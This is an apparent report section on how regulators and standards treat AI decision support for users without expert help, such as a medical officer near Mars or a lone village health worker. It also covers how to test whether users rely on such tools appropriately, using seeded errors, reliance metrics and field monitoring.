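| What the overseer must be able to do | What this is worth to the medical officer near Mars |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice malfunctions | Useful if the officer learns before launch which kinds of patient the developer never tested |
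| Remain aware of automation bias | A reminder to be careful, but no help in telling which advice is wrong |
| Interpret the output correctly | Useful if the officer knows what "60%" means |
| Ignore, override or reverse the output | The officer can ignore the recommendation, but cannot take back an injected drug |
| Stop the system safely | The software stops, but the patient still needs treatment |

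Article 14 doesn't require the developer to find out whether users override the right recommendations.

The Act requires a second person only when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. The deployer may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law can waive this for police and border authorities. Article 14 has no such rule for medical decisions, and a health worker on her own could not follow one, though a ship's crew of four could.

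The Omnibus also weakened a general duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, and now have to take measures to help staff learn about it. Legislators argued that the stricter duty did not suit every type of organisation and particularly burdened small ones.

### The FDA's independent-review test

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers explanation when deciding which decision support software is a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes software that meets four criteria, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) describes how the agency interprets them. The current version, dated 29 January 2026, replaced one from 6 January. The guidance, unlike the statute, is not binding, so developers may satisfy the criteria in other ways.

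To avoid regulation as a device, software must:

- not analyse medical images, signals or patterns, such as continuous glucose readings
- work from medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and guidelines
- support a health professional, not a patient or caregiver, without replacing that professional's judgement
- let the professional independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

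For the last criterion, the FDA recommends that developers name the intended users and patients, list the information the software needs, and describe in plain language how it works and how they validated it. Developers should also have the software flag missing or unexpected patient data in its output. They should put the information that matters most for the decision first to avoid overloading users.

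The FDA gives an example of software that recommends follow-up after a mammogram, based on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. Despite this large amount of data, the software fails because professionals can't see which facts from the patient's record it used, which variables mattered most, or whether the validation cases were independent of the training cases.

Software that supports urgent decisions also fails the fourth criterion. The FDA reasons that a professional who must act quickly is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation, and that automation bias increases under time pressure. It supports the second point with a single conference paper from 2004. According to JD Supra's *FDA Finalizes Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, the 2022 version of the guidance placed urgency under the third criterion, on supporting professionals. The 2026 version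 moved it to the fourth, which fits the FDA's reasoning better because the problem is a lack of time for review.

Software that fails the test can still be sold legally, but the FDA regulates it as a device, and depending on the risk, the developer may need the agency's clearance or approval first. This makes sense for remote settings, because when users can't review the advice, someone else needs to review the tool beforehand.

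One of the FDA's examples closely resembles the case near Mars. In it, software uses a radiologist's report on a head scan to indicate whether a patient with a suspected stroke should receive a specific drug. The FDA classifies the software as a device because it recommends a specific treatment and the decision is urgent. The medical officer near Mars would have even less information, with neither a scan nor a radiologist.

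However, the classification depends on what the software is intended to do. A developer could design a tool for hospital doctors making non-urgent decisions and avoid device regulation. If a shipping company then installed it, a medic might use it in an emergency without time to review its advice or any assurance that the FDA had examined it.

### A health worker alone in a clinic

Suppose a health worker is alone in a village clinic with a coughing child. She enters the child's age, temperature and breathing rate, and a tool lists treatment options with the guideline behind each. The table applies the FDA's test to this tool and to some variations:

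| Question | Points towards passing | Points towards failing |
|---|---|---|
| Is she a health professional? | She has a licence, registration or certificate from a governing body | She has basic training but no such credential |
| What does the tool analyse? | A breathing rate that she counts and types in | A photograph of the child or a recording of the cough |
| What does it give her? | A list of options to consider | A definitive diagnosis |
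| Does she have time? | The child is stable | The child is struggling to breathe |
| Can she see the basis? | The guideline and the facts about the child are on the device | The basis is behind a link that she can't open offline |

If only one option is clinically appropriate, the FDA does not intend to enforce its device requirements just because a tool recommends only that option. The tool must still meet the other criteria.

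The pneumonia app from the Uttar Pradesh interviews would fail because it scans the child with a phone. The tool that uses typed measurements could pass, and the health worker could properly review some of its advice, for instance by comparing the breath count she took with the guideline's cutoff.

The studies behind the tool would be harder to assess. The FDA wants users to be able to judge whether the patients in these studies resemble their own. If a village health worker reads that they all came from city hospitals, she learns that the stated accuracy may not apply in her village, but she still doesn't know how accurate the tool would be there. If a language model produced the advice without applying a published rule, she has no cutoff to compare with her count. She can only judge whether the model's reasons sound sensible, and the earlier experiments on explanations suggest that this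 seldom exposes wrong advice.

A professional can carry out the FDA's independent review using the developer's documents and their own medical knowledge. The guidance does not require a separate test or a second person to be available to check the tool's answer. If the clinic has run out of malaria tests, the health worker may understand exactly why the tool suggested malaria and still have no way to find out whether it is right.

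So a trained health worker working alone could reasonably meet the test for a stable patient when the advice follows a published rule and depends on signs she can observe, but not in an emergency. For advice based on patterns a model learned from data, the documents might satisfy the FDA without enabling her to catch a mistake. Usability testing could reveal this, but the guidance mentions it only as something developers may need "in some cases" and sets no pass mark.

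### Aviation and the timing of explanations

Pilots cannot stop a flight to look for advice, so aviation regulators have had to consider explanations that pilots must use under time pressure. Airline pilots are still less isolated than a Mars crew, since they normally have a colleague beside them and a controller on the radio.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to Unmanned Airspace, EASA opened them to public comment for three months and planned a second proposal for 2026. The specifications are a general framework and are not yet binding. The second proposal would connect them to existing aviation rules. EASA's terms of reference for this work include the rules on aircrew, air traffic controllers and aerodromes.

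EASA groups AI systems by how they relate to the user. Level 1 systems assist a person, and at Level 2 the person and the AI work as a team. The proposed specifications cover both levels, which would include most decision support. At Level 3, advanced automation, the user may be somewhere else or absent. In contrast, a medical officer near Mars is with the patient but far from the experts. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that the requirements would depend on how much authority a system has and how it affects safety.

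An earlier EASA concept paper separates explanations for users from those for developers and accident investigators. For users, it asks developers to:

- decide which outputs need an explanation
- match the amount of detail to the task, the situation and the user's expertise
- choose when the explanation appears, taking account of how urgent the decision is
- let the user ask for more detail
- make sure that the explanation is valid
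- warn the user about unsafe operating conditions in time to act.

A remote medic would benefit from all six objectives. The FDA treats urgency as a reason to regulate the software, whereas EASA also treats it as a design problem, which is more helpful to someone who has to act even without time to read. But the objectives cover only the explanation and don't address the decision that follows.

### What NASA measures

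NASA's human-system standard, NASA-STD-3001, covers crew health in one volume and human factors and living conditions in another. It applies to NASA's human spaceflight programmes but is not a law. The programmes turn it into requirements for their own spacecraft and contractors, and can adapt it to the mission.

The second volume, which NASA revised in 2023, includes measurable requirements for the displays and controls that crews use. Interfaces must score at least 85 out of 100 on NASA's version of a standard usability questionnaire. Crew members rate their mental workload on a ten-point scale, and the rating must not exceed 3 for normal tasks or 6 for abnormal ones. The standard also limits how often an interface's design may cause errors. To show that a product meets these limits, the developer has to watch people use it.

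These measures would reveal a confusing screen but might miss a misleading recommendation. An officer who quickly accepts a recommendation for the wrong drug might still report a low workload and rate the tool very easy to use. The limit on errors would help only if the test included wrong advice and counted following it as an error.

NASA also maintains a list of about 30 risks to crew health and performance. One is inadequate human-systems integration, meaning that the crew, equipment, software and procedures don't work together well enough. NASA's description of this risk begins with the loss of real-time support from the ground. Without that support, a crew might be unable to handle an unexpected critical fault or might miss a dangerous mistake in a procedure. The description fits a remote setting, but the list mainly guides research and planning and doesn't set a standard that a tool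 must meet.

### Voluntary frameworks

In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) says that a system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs, that its intended users should be able to understand them, and that they should correctly reflect how the system produced the output. The fourth principle, knowledge limits, is that a system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for and only when it is confident enough in its output. In NIST's example, a bird-identification system that receives a picture of an apple should report that it found no bird rather than name a species.

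Knowledge limits matter most to a user without help, who may have no other protection against a confident answer about an unfamiliar case. But NIST does not set a confidence level or cover what the user should do when the tool declines to answer. In the Thai eye clinics, the next step depended on the referral rules and the distance to a hospital.

The engineering association IEEE defines levels of transparency for autonomous systems in its standard 7001, from 0 (none) to 5. It sets separate levels for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators and legal experts. For users, they are:

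| Level | What the user receives |
|---|---|
| 1 | Written information, including examples of how the system behaves |
| 2 | Interactive training |
| 3 | A brief explanation, on request, of what the system has just done |
| 4 | An answer to what the system would do in a different situation |
| 5 | Continuous explanation that adapts to the user |

A ship's medic would gain most from levels 2 and 4 before leaving port, while there is time to explore the tool and experts are available to correct misunderstandings. In an emergency, a higher level is not always better, because continuous explanation could slow the medic down. The standard is testable because an assessor can check whether a product has each feature, but this check doesn't show whether the feature helps anyone make better decisions.

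ISO/IEC TS 6254, a 2025 technical specification from two international standards bodies, describes what different groups want from explainability and the methods that can provide it. For example, it could help a team decide whether to explain an output by showing similar cases or by listing influential inputs. A technical specification is less settled than a full international standard, and compliance is voluntary unless a contract or regulator requires it.

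### Providing information or demonstrating behaviour

| Instrument | Force in October 2026 | What the developer must show | Provision for a user with no one to consult |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Binding, but does not apply yet | Clear instructions and enough transparency | None specific |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Binding, but does not apply yet | A design that people can understand, override and stop | None; requires two people for some biometric identification |
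| FDA guidance | Non-binding interpretation of a binding law | Enough information for a professional to review the basis | None specific; urgent tools remain devices |
| EASA specifications | Proposal | Trustworthy design, including human factors | None specific, but the concept paper covers urgency |
| NASA-STD-3001 | Applies to NASA programmes | Measured usability, workload and error rates | Separate risk list addresses loss of ground support |
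| NIST principles | Voluntary | Nothing; developers choose how to apply them | Abstention beyond the tool's limits, but no fallback |
| IEEE 7001 | Voluntary | Features for the chosen level of transparency | None specific |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Voluntary | Nothing specific about users' decisions | None specific |

NASA's standard is the only one in the table that sets numerical limits on how people perform with a product. None of the eight sets a minimum share of wrong advice that users must reject or of correct advice that they must follow.

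The texts are usually written as if the user can consult somebody, though few state this outright. Someone who overrides a tool needs another plan, and someone who finds a gap in its reasoning needs a way to fill it. A hospital doctor usually has both. A developer can therefore meet every requirement for an override button and still leave a lone health worker with no better option than to follow the tool.

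### Flexible wording or measurable duties?

Regulators have good reasons for flexible wording. Article 14 makes oversight depend on a system's risks, autonomy and context of use because it has to cover very different products. A law that required users to catch 80% of wrong advice might be too lenient for a drug with irreversible effects and needlessly strict for advice that the user can correct the next day. The right threshold also depends on the user, as the medical officer and the less trained crewmate showed. A fixed number would give developers a reason to choose a test they will pass, such as one that includes only obvious errors.

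Detailed conditions can also keep useful products off the market, which is a loss for clinics with no physician. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics of the FDA's 2022 guidance, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that it held back innovation by imposing conditions the statute did not require. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, report that the FDA commissioner presented the 2026 revision as a way to cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation. They found it unusual that the agency made such substantial changes without asking for public comment.

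Critics reply that vague duties are easy to meet on paper. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act names, and that the Act's legislative history does not explain why. An inspector can check whether a manual warns about the bias, but can hardly tell whether a tired clinician stayed aware of it while treating a patient. Awareness may not be enough, since wrong advice misled even the AI-trained physicians in Lahore.

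Laux and Ruschemeier also argue that the Act's division of responsibility does not match the causes of the problem. Only the developer can redesign a misleading display, while the organisation that deploys the tool controls training, workload and staffing, including whether an isolated clinic has a second health worker. They want technical standards to draw on research into automation bias and hold both developers and deployers accountable. They also question whether the law should regulate the risk of this bias itself instead of only requiring awareness of it. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published a *Human oversight guideline* on Article 14, so some of the detail could come from such documents without a change in the law.

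Other critics doubt that a person in the loop provides much protection. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the researcher Johannes Walter complains that too many people see human oversight as a panacea. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, supports an alternative from the researcher Ben Green, which would require an institution that wants to use an AI system to justify it, evaluate it and submit it to democratic review. Evaluation before use suits remote settings particularly well, because it can be done while experts are still available.

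The two sides are closer than they seem, because a regulator can require a measurement without setting the same threshold for everyone. Each developer could name the intended users and setting, choose and justify an acceptance criterion, test the tool with such users and publish the result. NASA's standard already combines numerical limits with freedom to adapt them. Such testing would cost small developers more than writing a manual, so a regulator might require it only for tools used in decisions that are urgent or hard to reverse. The rule would also have to treat use without expert help as a separate setting. Otherwise, a developer could test a tool on hospital doctors who can call colleagues, and a health worker working alone would have no evidence about how people in her position use it.

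## How can one test whether users rely on a tool appropriately?

A useful test records separately what people do when the tool's advice is right and what they do when it is wrong. Developers who have to publish evidence about users may instead choose what is easiest to measure, such as whether people trust the tool, like it or agree with it. A tool can do well on all three while its users accept most of its mistakes.

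Few medical studies test whether users rely on AI appropriately. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies of people working with AI in healthcare, of which 57 measured trust, some in more than one way. Forty-one asked participants how much they trusted the AI, 17 observed behaviour such as how often clinicians overrode it, and only six measured whether trust matched the AI's performance.

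### Why ratings and agreement mislead

People who report more trust in a tool tend to follow its advice more often, but the correlation is modest. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' answers to a trust questionnaire explained about 18% of the variation in how often they agreed with the AI. The questionnaire alone would therefore be a poor measure of who relied on the AI, and it would not show whether they did so in the right cases.

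Trust ratings can also stay the same while behaviour changes. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, asked 200 people recruited online to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI. Half of them also saw which words had most influenced the AI. Average trust was almost identical, at 4.40 out of 7 for people who saw the words and 4.45 for those who didn't. But people who saw the words were more likely to switch from a wrong answer to the AI's right one.

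User satisfaction is also a poor guide to whether people rely on a tool appropriately. The health workers in Kano liked their tool even though they could barely tell its good recommendations from its bad ones.

Researchers often measure behaviour too coarsely. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments. Eight reported how often users agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often users changed their minds after seeing its advice. Measuring agreement treats accepting a wrong drug recommendation as a success, and a change of mind may be from right to wrong. Sixteen experiments reported how many final decisions were right, which is more informative but doesn't distinguish accepting wrong advice from rejecting correct advice.

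### Counting the two errors separately

Schemmer and colleagues propose a test in which each participant answers alone, sees the advice and then answers again. The first answer shows what the person would have done without the tool. The researchers then calculate two shares:

- **Relative AI reliance:** of the cases in which the user was initially wrong and the advice was right, the share in which the user switched to the advice.
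- **Relative self-reliance:** of the cases in which the user was initially right and the advice was wrong, the share in which the user held out.

Suppose two groups of medical officers each work through 100 simulated emergencies. As before, the tool is right in 90 cases and the officers alone in 70. To keep the example simple, the officers and the tool are never wrong about the same case, so both are right in 60 cases, and there the officers keep their answers. The groups differ only in their final answers to the other 40. Following wrong advice does 400 units of harm, and an officer's own mistake does 100.

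| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Initially wrong, switched to right advice | 21 of 30 (0.70) | 25 of 30 (0.83) |
| Initially right, held out against wrong advice | 4 of 10 (0.40) | 8 of 10 (0.80) |
| Final agreement with the tool | 87% | 87% |
| Final decisions that are right | 85% | 93% |
| Average harm per case | 33 | 13 |

Both groups agreed with the tool equally often, but Group A did two and a half times as much harm. With the tool, Group A's accuracy rose from 70% to 85%, but its average harm also rose, from 30 units to 33, because it accepted six pieces of wrong advice with irreversible effects.

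Counting all right advice together would also make Group A's reliance look better than it was. The group followed 81 of the 90 right recommendations, or 90%, which is enough to meet one of the two parts of the acceptance criterion in the Mars specification. But in 60 of those cases the officers already had the right answer. Their initial answers also improve the estimate of harm. The formula used to set the criterion gives 27.9 units for the same rates, because it assigns average harm to an officer's own plan whenever advice is rejected. In this test, all nine plans that officers used instead of right advice were wrong.

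The two shares can move in opposite directions, so testers need to report both. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations with examples led to higher relative AI reliance than explanations that marked influential inputs, but lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. In the hotel-review experiment, highlighting words raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%, while relative self-reliance fell from 71.9% to 69.5%. Schemmer and colleagues concluded that people had not simply become more willing to accept advice. The drop in self-reliance could easily be due to chance, but the experiment was too small to rule out a real fall of several points. Judging hotel reviews online is also very different from treating a patient on a ship.

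These measures leave out cases in which the user and the tool agree from the start. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that reliance can't be inferred from such cases, because the user might have given the same answer without the tool. But the patient still comes to harm if both are wrong, so testers should report how often this happens alongside the two shares.

Asking for an initial answer may also change the result, since people tend to stick to their first assessment. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes an online experiment on predicting re-arrest that found no clear difference in accuracy with and without an initial answer. Medical emergencies may be different, so if the real tool will not ask for an initial answer, some participants should test it without giving one.

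### Accepting too much, or accepting the wrong cases

Group A has two possible problems. It may accept too much advice overall, or it may be unable to tell which advice is wrong. Signal detection theory, which researchers use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, separates the two. Let H be the share of right advice that users accept and F the share of wrong advice that they accept. The function z converts each share into a position on a bell curve, with 50% at zero. Then:

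discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

response bias: c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Users who accept right and wrong advice equally often have a d′ of zero. A negative c means that users tend to accept advice whatever its quality. In the 40 cases where officer and tool disagreed, Group A accepted 70% of the right advice and 60% of the wrong advice. This gives a d′ of 0.27, which means the group barely distinguished right advice from wrong, and a c of −0.39, which means it tended to accept both. Group B distinguished them much better, with a d′ of 1.81, and had little bias towards accepting advice, with a c of −0.06.

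Explanations may change how much advice users accept without helping them judge which advice is right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But participants overrode 40.0% of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers found no evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

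According to *Beyond AI advice*, a neutral response bias is best when users and the AI are about equally accurate. Otherwise the best bias depends on which of them is more accurate and on how much harm wrong advice does. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) found that people using AI that makes recommendations, including experts, settled for less evidence than people using a different design, even though their overall accuracy was similar.

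Guo and colleagues measure how much each problem worsens decisions. They compare users with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and always chooses the better of the user's answer and the AI's. They then calculate how well that decision-maker would do if forced to accept the AI's answer as often as the users did. The gap between the two ideal results is the performance lost by relying on the AI too much or too little. The gap between the forced result and the users' actual result is the performance lost by accepting advice in the wrong cases.

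Suppose an ideal officer could always tell whether the tool's answer or their own was right. This officer would accept the tool's answer in 30 of the 40 disagreements and do no harm. Group A accepted it in 27. An ideal officer limited to 27 would leave three right recommendations unused and do 3 units of harm per case. Group A did 33, so 3 units came from accepting too little advice and 30 from choosing the wrong cases in which to accept it. In practice, no officer can identify every mistake, so the ideal shows the best possible result and should not be used as a target.

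Guo and colleagues used this method to re-examine the law-school logic questions from Bansal's experiment. Participants had relied on the AI more than was ideal, but this lowered their performance only slightly. They fell short of the ideal result mostly because they accepted advice on the wrong questions. For many designs, telling users to trust the AI less would therefore achieve little, and it would be more useful to give them information that distinguishes one case from another. The ideal result is an estimate because the researchers had limited data for each question and answer, but a more cautious calculation led to the same conclusions.

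Their method can also show that a test is poor before anyone runs it. In another experiment they re-examined, the AI was so much better than people at spotting fake hotel reviews that even an ideal user would have gained almost nothing by adding their own judgment to the AI's. Such a test can reward people for accepting all of the AI's answers, and it can reveal little about whether they know when to reject one.

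### Planting wrong advice

A good tool makes so few mistakes that testers need to insert wrong advice deliberately. If the tool is wrong in 2% of cases, a test with 500 cases will contain about ten errors. Officers who are right 70% of the time on their own would start with the right answer in about seven of those, and only these seven would show whether they keep it when the tool contradicts them. To measure a rejection rate of 80% to within ten percentage points, testers need about 60 such cases. Getting them would take more than 4,000 cases at the tool's natural error rate, but only about 90 pieces of inserted wrong advice, shared among several officers.

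Seeded errors can distort the test if they are too frequent. The AI in the hotel-review experiment was right 86% of the time, but the researchers chose reviews so that half its advice to participants was wrong. Both Lahore trials did much the same. People may become suspicious when errors are common and careless when they are rare, so the rejection rate in such a test may not hold in ordinary use. Testers can calculate the two shares separately and combine them using the tool's real error rate, but this assumes that users would behave the same at that rate. Testers could check this with a longer session that has only a few seeded errors.

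Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones. A tester might invent a dose ten times too high, while the tool's own mistakes are plausible diagnoses that fit most of the symptoms. It is better to run the tool on past cases with known diagnoses, collect its mistakes and use them in the test. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which have a pattern that people may learn to recognise, from random errors, which nobody can detect. If officers miss mistakes they could have caught with the equipment on board, the display or the training needs improvement.

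The test itself could also make users distrust a good tool. Strong and colleagues found studies in which clinicians' trust collapsed after they saw the AI make errors, even though it was performing about as well as expected. An officer who remembers ten planted errors might later reject the correct drug. Testers should therefore reveal the planted errors afterwards, state the tool's real error rate and let the officer practise at that rate before launch. They should keep planted errors out of live care, because the officer might act on one before anyone could intervene.

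### From stored cases to real patients

More realistic tests carry more risk, so a team should start with the least realistic and move to the next stage only when the tool meets the criterion for the current one.

| Test | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, on local cases | Accuracy, calibration and typical mistakes | What users do with the advice |
| Users in simulation, with the real delay and no helper | How users respond to right and wrong advice | How they behave with a real patient |
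| Supervised field use | Problems with equipment, workload and incomplete notes | How they behave when nobody can step in |
| Monitoring in normal use | Changes over months or years | Often, whether a given decision was right |

The team should test the version of the tool that will run offline, on cases from the kind of place where people will use it, including cases with blurred photographs and missing measurements. Few such cases exist for astronauts, so the team has to add simulated ones and treat the results as provisional. The team also should not choose a model on accuracy alone. A mathematical analysis in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) shows that a less accurate model can lead to better decisions if its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones more clearly.

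In the simulation, an officer who sends a question to Earth should wait as long as a crew near Mars would, up to 44 minutes for signal travel alone. Researchers in the room should not help. These conditions matter because astronauts learn to depend on helpers. According to *Assessing Crew Medical Officer Preparedness for International Space Station Missions* (2024), medical officers' training focuses on onboard equipment and on communicating well with experts on the ground. A test with a physician on the line could make both the officer and the tool look better than they would be without that help.

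The simulation should also include the crewmates who would take over if the officer fell ill. Ejenta's *Intelligent Systems to Support Crew Health and Performance During Earth-Independent Medical Operations* describes software that can guide an untrained user through an ultrasound examination. Testing whether such a user would notice wrong guidance requires separate seeded errors.

The Kano study, in which a physician treated every patient, is a model for supervised field use. The supervising physician should also score the plans, since reviewers who read only the notes may judge them differently. But a health worker who knows that a physician will see the patient next may take less care than one who works alone. The physician can reduce supervision gradually, starting with decisions that the worker can reverse. At first the physician approves plans before treatment, then reviews them the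 same day, and later reviews them once a week.

### NASA's examination of a medical assistant

Google and NASA adapted a medical school exam to test an early version of their Crew Medical Officer Digital Assistant. In the original exam, called an objective structured clinical examination, students work through standard cases while examiners mark them on a fixed scoring sheet. *Objective Structured Clinical Evaluation* (Nelson et al., 2025) describes the adapted test, in which a volunteer played the crew medical officer and used the assistant on simulated spaceflight cases. Physicians compared the AI's recommendations with expert clinicians' decisions and marked its diagnoses, speed and proposed treatments.

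NASA (2025) reports that the assistant scored 74% for flank pain, 80% for ear pain and 88% for an ankle injury. The scores covered treatment as well as diagnosis, so 74% is not the share of flank pain patients it diagnosed correctly. The assistant scored lower on treatment than on diagnosis, and it sometimes struggled with complex cases that depended on context. These weaknesses are a concern for a crew near Mars, where the greatest danger may come from the drug the tool recommends.

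Three physicians, one of them an astronaut, marked the assistant's performances. The correlations between their scores ranged from 0.74 to almost 1, so they ranked the performances similarly, but they did not necessarily give the same marks. If one examiner always marked ten points lower, the scores would still correlate perfectly. *How Google and NASA are testing AI for medical care in space* (Kelly, 2025), an article on Google's website, describes the trials as covering "a wide range of medical scenarios", but three scores are a narrow basis for that claim. The assistant used Llama 3.1, an older model, so a current one might do better.

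The examination was more realistic than a written test because the AI assistant had to work with a person. But the physicians graded the AI's recommendations, not the volunteer's decisions, so the score could have been the same whether the volunteer believed everything or questioned everything. Nelson and colleagues report no measure of the volunteer's reliance and no comparison with the volunteer working alone. NASA's 2026 account of the ultrasound demonstration also reports no results on reliance.

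NASA could add these measures without changing the method much. The volunteer would commit to a plan before seeing the AI's recommendation and state a final plan afterwards. Some recommendations would contain deliberate errors, and the physicians would mark both of the volunteer's plans as well as the AI's advice. The test would need several volunteers with a medical officer's training, since one person's habits could determine the result.

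### Compared with what?

Strong and colleagues found that 121 of the 140 studies reported favourable results for people working with AI. But 54 of the 140 did not compare people with and without AI, so a favourable result often meant only that users found the AI useful or acceptable.

Even comparing a tool with no help can overstate its value. Suppose medical officers cause 30 units of harm per case without help, 13 with the tool, and 16 with a one-page paper protocol that includes measuring blood sugar and asking about head injuries. The tool prevents 17 units compared with no help but only 3 compared with the protocol, which needs no battery and never produces a confident wrong diagnosis. The team might keep the paper protocol and use the tool only for conditions the protocol does not cover.

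The other realistic alternative to the tool is an expert on Earth whose answers arrive late. The value of a late answer depends on how quickly the patient is getting worse, so the team should compare the tool with the expert separately for each type of condition, at the delay expected in that phase of the mission. The team could also test the tool and the expert together to see whether officers change their plan when the expert contradicts the tool.

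An officer who has used the protocol in one session will remember it in the next and may do better on the unaided cases as a result. Using separate groups for the aided and unaided cases avoids this problem if enough people can take part. Otherwise, the unaided cases should come first.

### Testing a crew of four

A single crew is too small to prove that a tool works. If one officer rejects 16 of 20 planted errors, their true rejection rate could plausibly be from about 58% to 92%. More cases would narrow the range, but the officer might start to recognise the planted errors.

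Developers can instead decide whether the tool is good enough by testing it with many people whose training is similar to the crew's, such as ship's medics or participants in simulated missions. Most existing research on reliance cannot replace these tests, because 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used lay people or online workers. The crew's own tests could then look for individual habits that training can correct. For example, one officer may accept anything when tired, while another may refuse all advice after seeing one mistake. Crew members should also practise in pairs, since the second person may support the tool's answer instead of checking it.

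A test before launch may also be out of date by the time of an emergency, because users may have lost skill by then. Strong and colleagues found few studies that discussed loss of skill and none that followed it systematically over time. If the officer's unaided accuracy falls from 70% to 60%, for example, the average harm from working alone rises from 30 to 40 units. The tool would then look as good as the officer without having improved, because following its irreversible advice unchecked also causes an average of 40 units of harm.

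To detect a decline in unaided skill, the crew could work through a few stored cases every month or two with the tool switched off. Answers given just before the tool's advice are a weaker measure, because people may put in less effort when they know help is coming. A comparison group that practises without the tool would show how much skill people lose anyway over a long mission. If the officers' scores fall, the crew can schedule more practice or set the tool to withhold its recommendation until the officer has entered a plan.

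### Monitoring when outcomes come late or never

Users' reliance on a tool and the tool's accuracy can both change after it goes into use. A clinic may start to see different patients, a sensor may wear out, or a software update may alter the advice. Only six of the 140 studies that Strong and colleagues reviewed proposed continued monitoring for a decline in performance.

Some warning signs can be detected without knowing outcomes. The device can record how often users accept its advice, whether they carry out the independent check, how often the tool withholds an answer and how its confidence changes. If an officer used to measure blood sugar in nine out of ten cases and now does so in three, somebody should ask why. But these records don't show whether the officer or the tool was right. A rise in acceptance could mean that the tool has improved, that recent cases were easy or that the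 officer has stopped thinking cases through.

The outcomes that reach a health worker can mislead her. In the earlier village example, the tool flags 116 of 1,000 patients, and 98 of those are not ill. If families report back from the hospital, she may hear about every one of these false alarms. The tool also misses two sick patients among the 884 it clears, but she may never hear about them. She could reasonably conclude that the tool's only fault is sending too many people to hospital, and begin to ignore its warnings.

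In principle, following up a random sample of the patients sent home would correct this picture, but a programme that contacts 50 of the 884 has an 89% chance of finding neither of the two missed cases. Programmes therefore need to pool results from many clinics and follow up more of the patients for whom a miss would be most dangerous. Where a definitive test exists, such as a laboratory test for malaria, they can give it to a random sample of patients regardless of what the tool and the health worker decided.

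When there is no definitive test, experts can review a sample of cases later. They should form their own opinion before seeing the tool's advice, to avoid being influenced by it. Penda's panel found that clinicians had not fully followed many justified alerts, which the clinics' outcome figures could not have revealed. Specialists could review cases from a crew near Mars every week, since a delay of minutes or hours would not affect the reviews. They would still depend on what the crew had recorded, so records of important cases should include original images and sensor readings as well as notes.

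The team can also test the tool without new outcomes by using stored cases with known answers. It can run these cases through the tool after every update and give users a few in training sessions with seeded errors. The team should decide in advance what happens if the results fall below the acceptance criterion. On a ship, where nobody may be able to repair the model, the device could stop recommending irreversible treatment and go back to displaying the paper protocol.

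## Which features of a setting change the design?

A display that suits a crew near Mars may be wrong for a village health worker, even if both use the same model. Ten features of a setting affect what the display should contain. Experiments support a few of the resulting design changes, while the rest come from field experience or argument.

### Help, checks and irreversible actions

A tool should show how long help will take next to how long the decision can wait. If the patient needs treatment before an answer can arrive, the first screen should show care that the user can start immediately. Otherwise, it should help the user prepare a good question.

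*Enabling Earth-Independent Medical Operations* (Mani, Pearce and colleagues, 2025) describes a Canadian Space Agency medical system designed along these lines. A crew near Mars would send a recorded ultrasound scan or a question to Earth and, if the software flagged nothing urgent, wait hours or days for an expert's answer. After a radio blackout, the system would send an up-to-date account of the patient instead of a backlog of old messages. If the software missed an emergency, the case would wait with the ordinary questions, so users need a way to mark a case as urgent themselves. The support for this design comes from engineering arguments rather than tests of how crews use it.

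If the user has an independent check, the display should prompt the user to enter its result before showing a recommendation. If there is no check, the display should show a notice that nothing on site can confirm the advice, so that users don't mistake a fluent explanation for confirmation. Experiments support this, since the highlighted maze routes reduced over-reliance when people could easily verify them. Explanations with deliberate gaps, meant to make people think, seem to work less well than complete ones. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which people accepted fewer wrong answers with partial AI solutions than with no explanation, but complete solutions worked better still.

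A crew can also run out of the tests it uses to check the tool's advice. The Canadian system would track supplies and detect when a procedure needs a missing item. The display should also show how many tests remain, because a crew may want to save the last one for a patient whose treatment depends on the result.

When the user cannot undo an action, the tool should require higher confidence before recommending it, show the best reversible alternative beside it and ask for confirmation. This recommendation follows from the expected-loss calculation and rests on argument, not empirical evidence. *AI Triage in Primary Care* (Alamoudi, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar for software that sorts patients by urgency, with a prompt for a human override in unusual, high-risk cases. Designers should reserve confirmation prompts for irreversible choices, including waiting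 when a delay could do lasting harm, because people who must confirm every minor step will soon confirm without reading.

### Time pressure and steps that force thought

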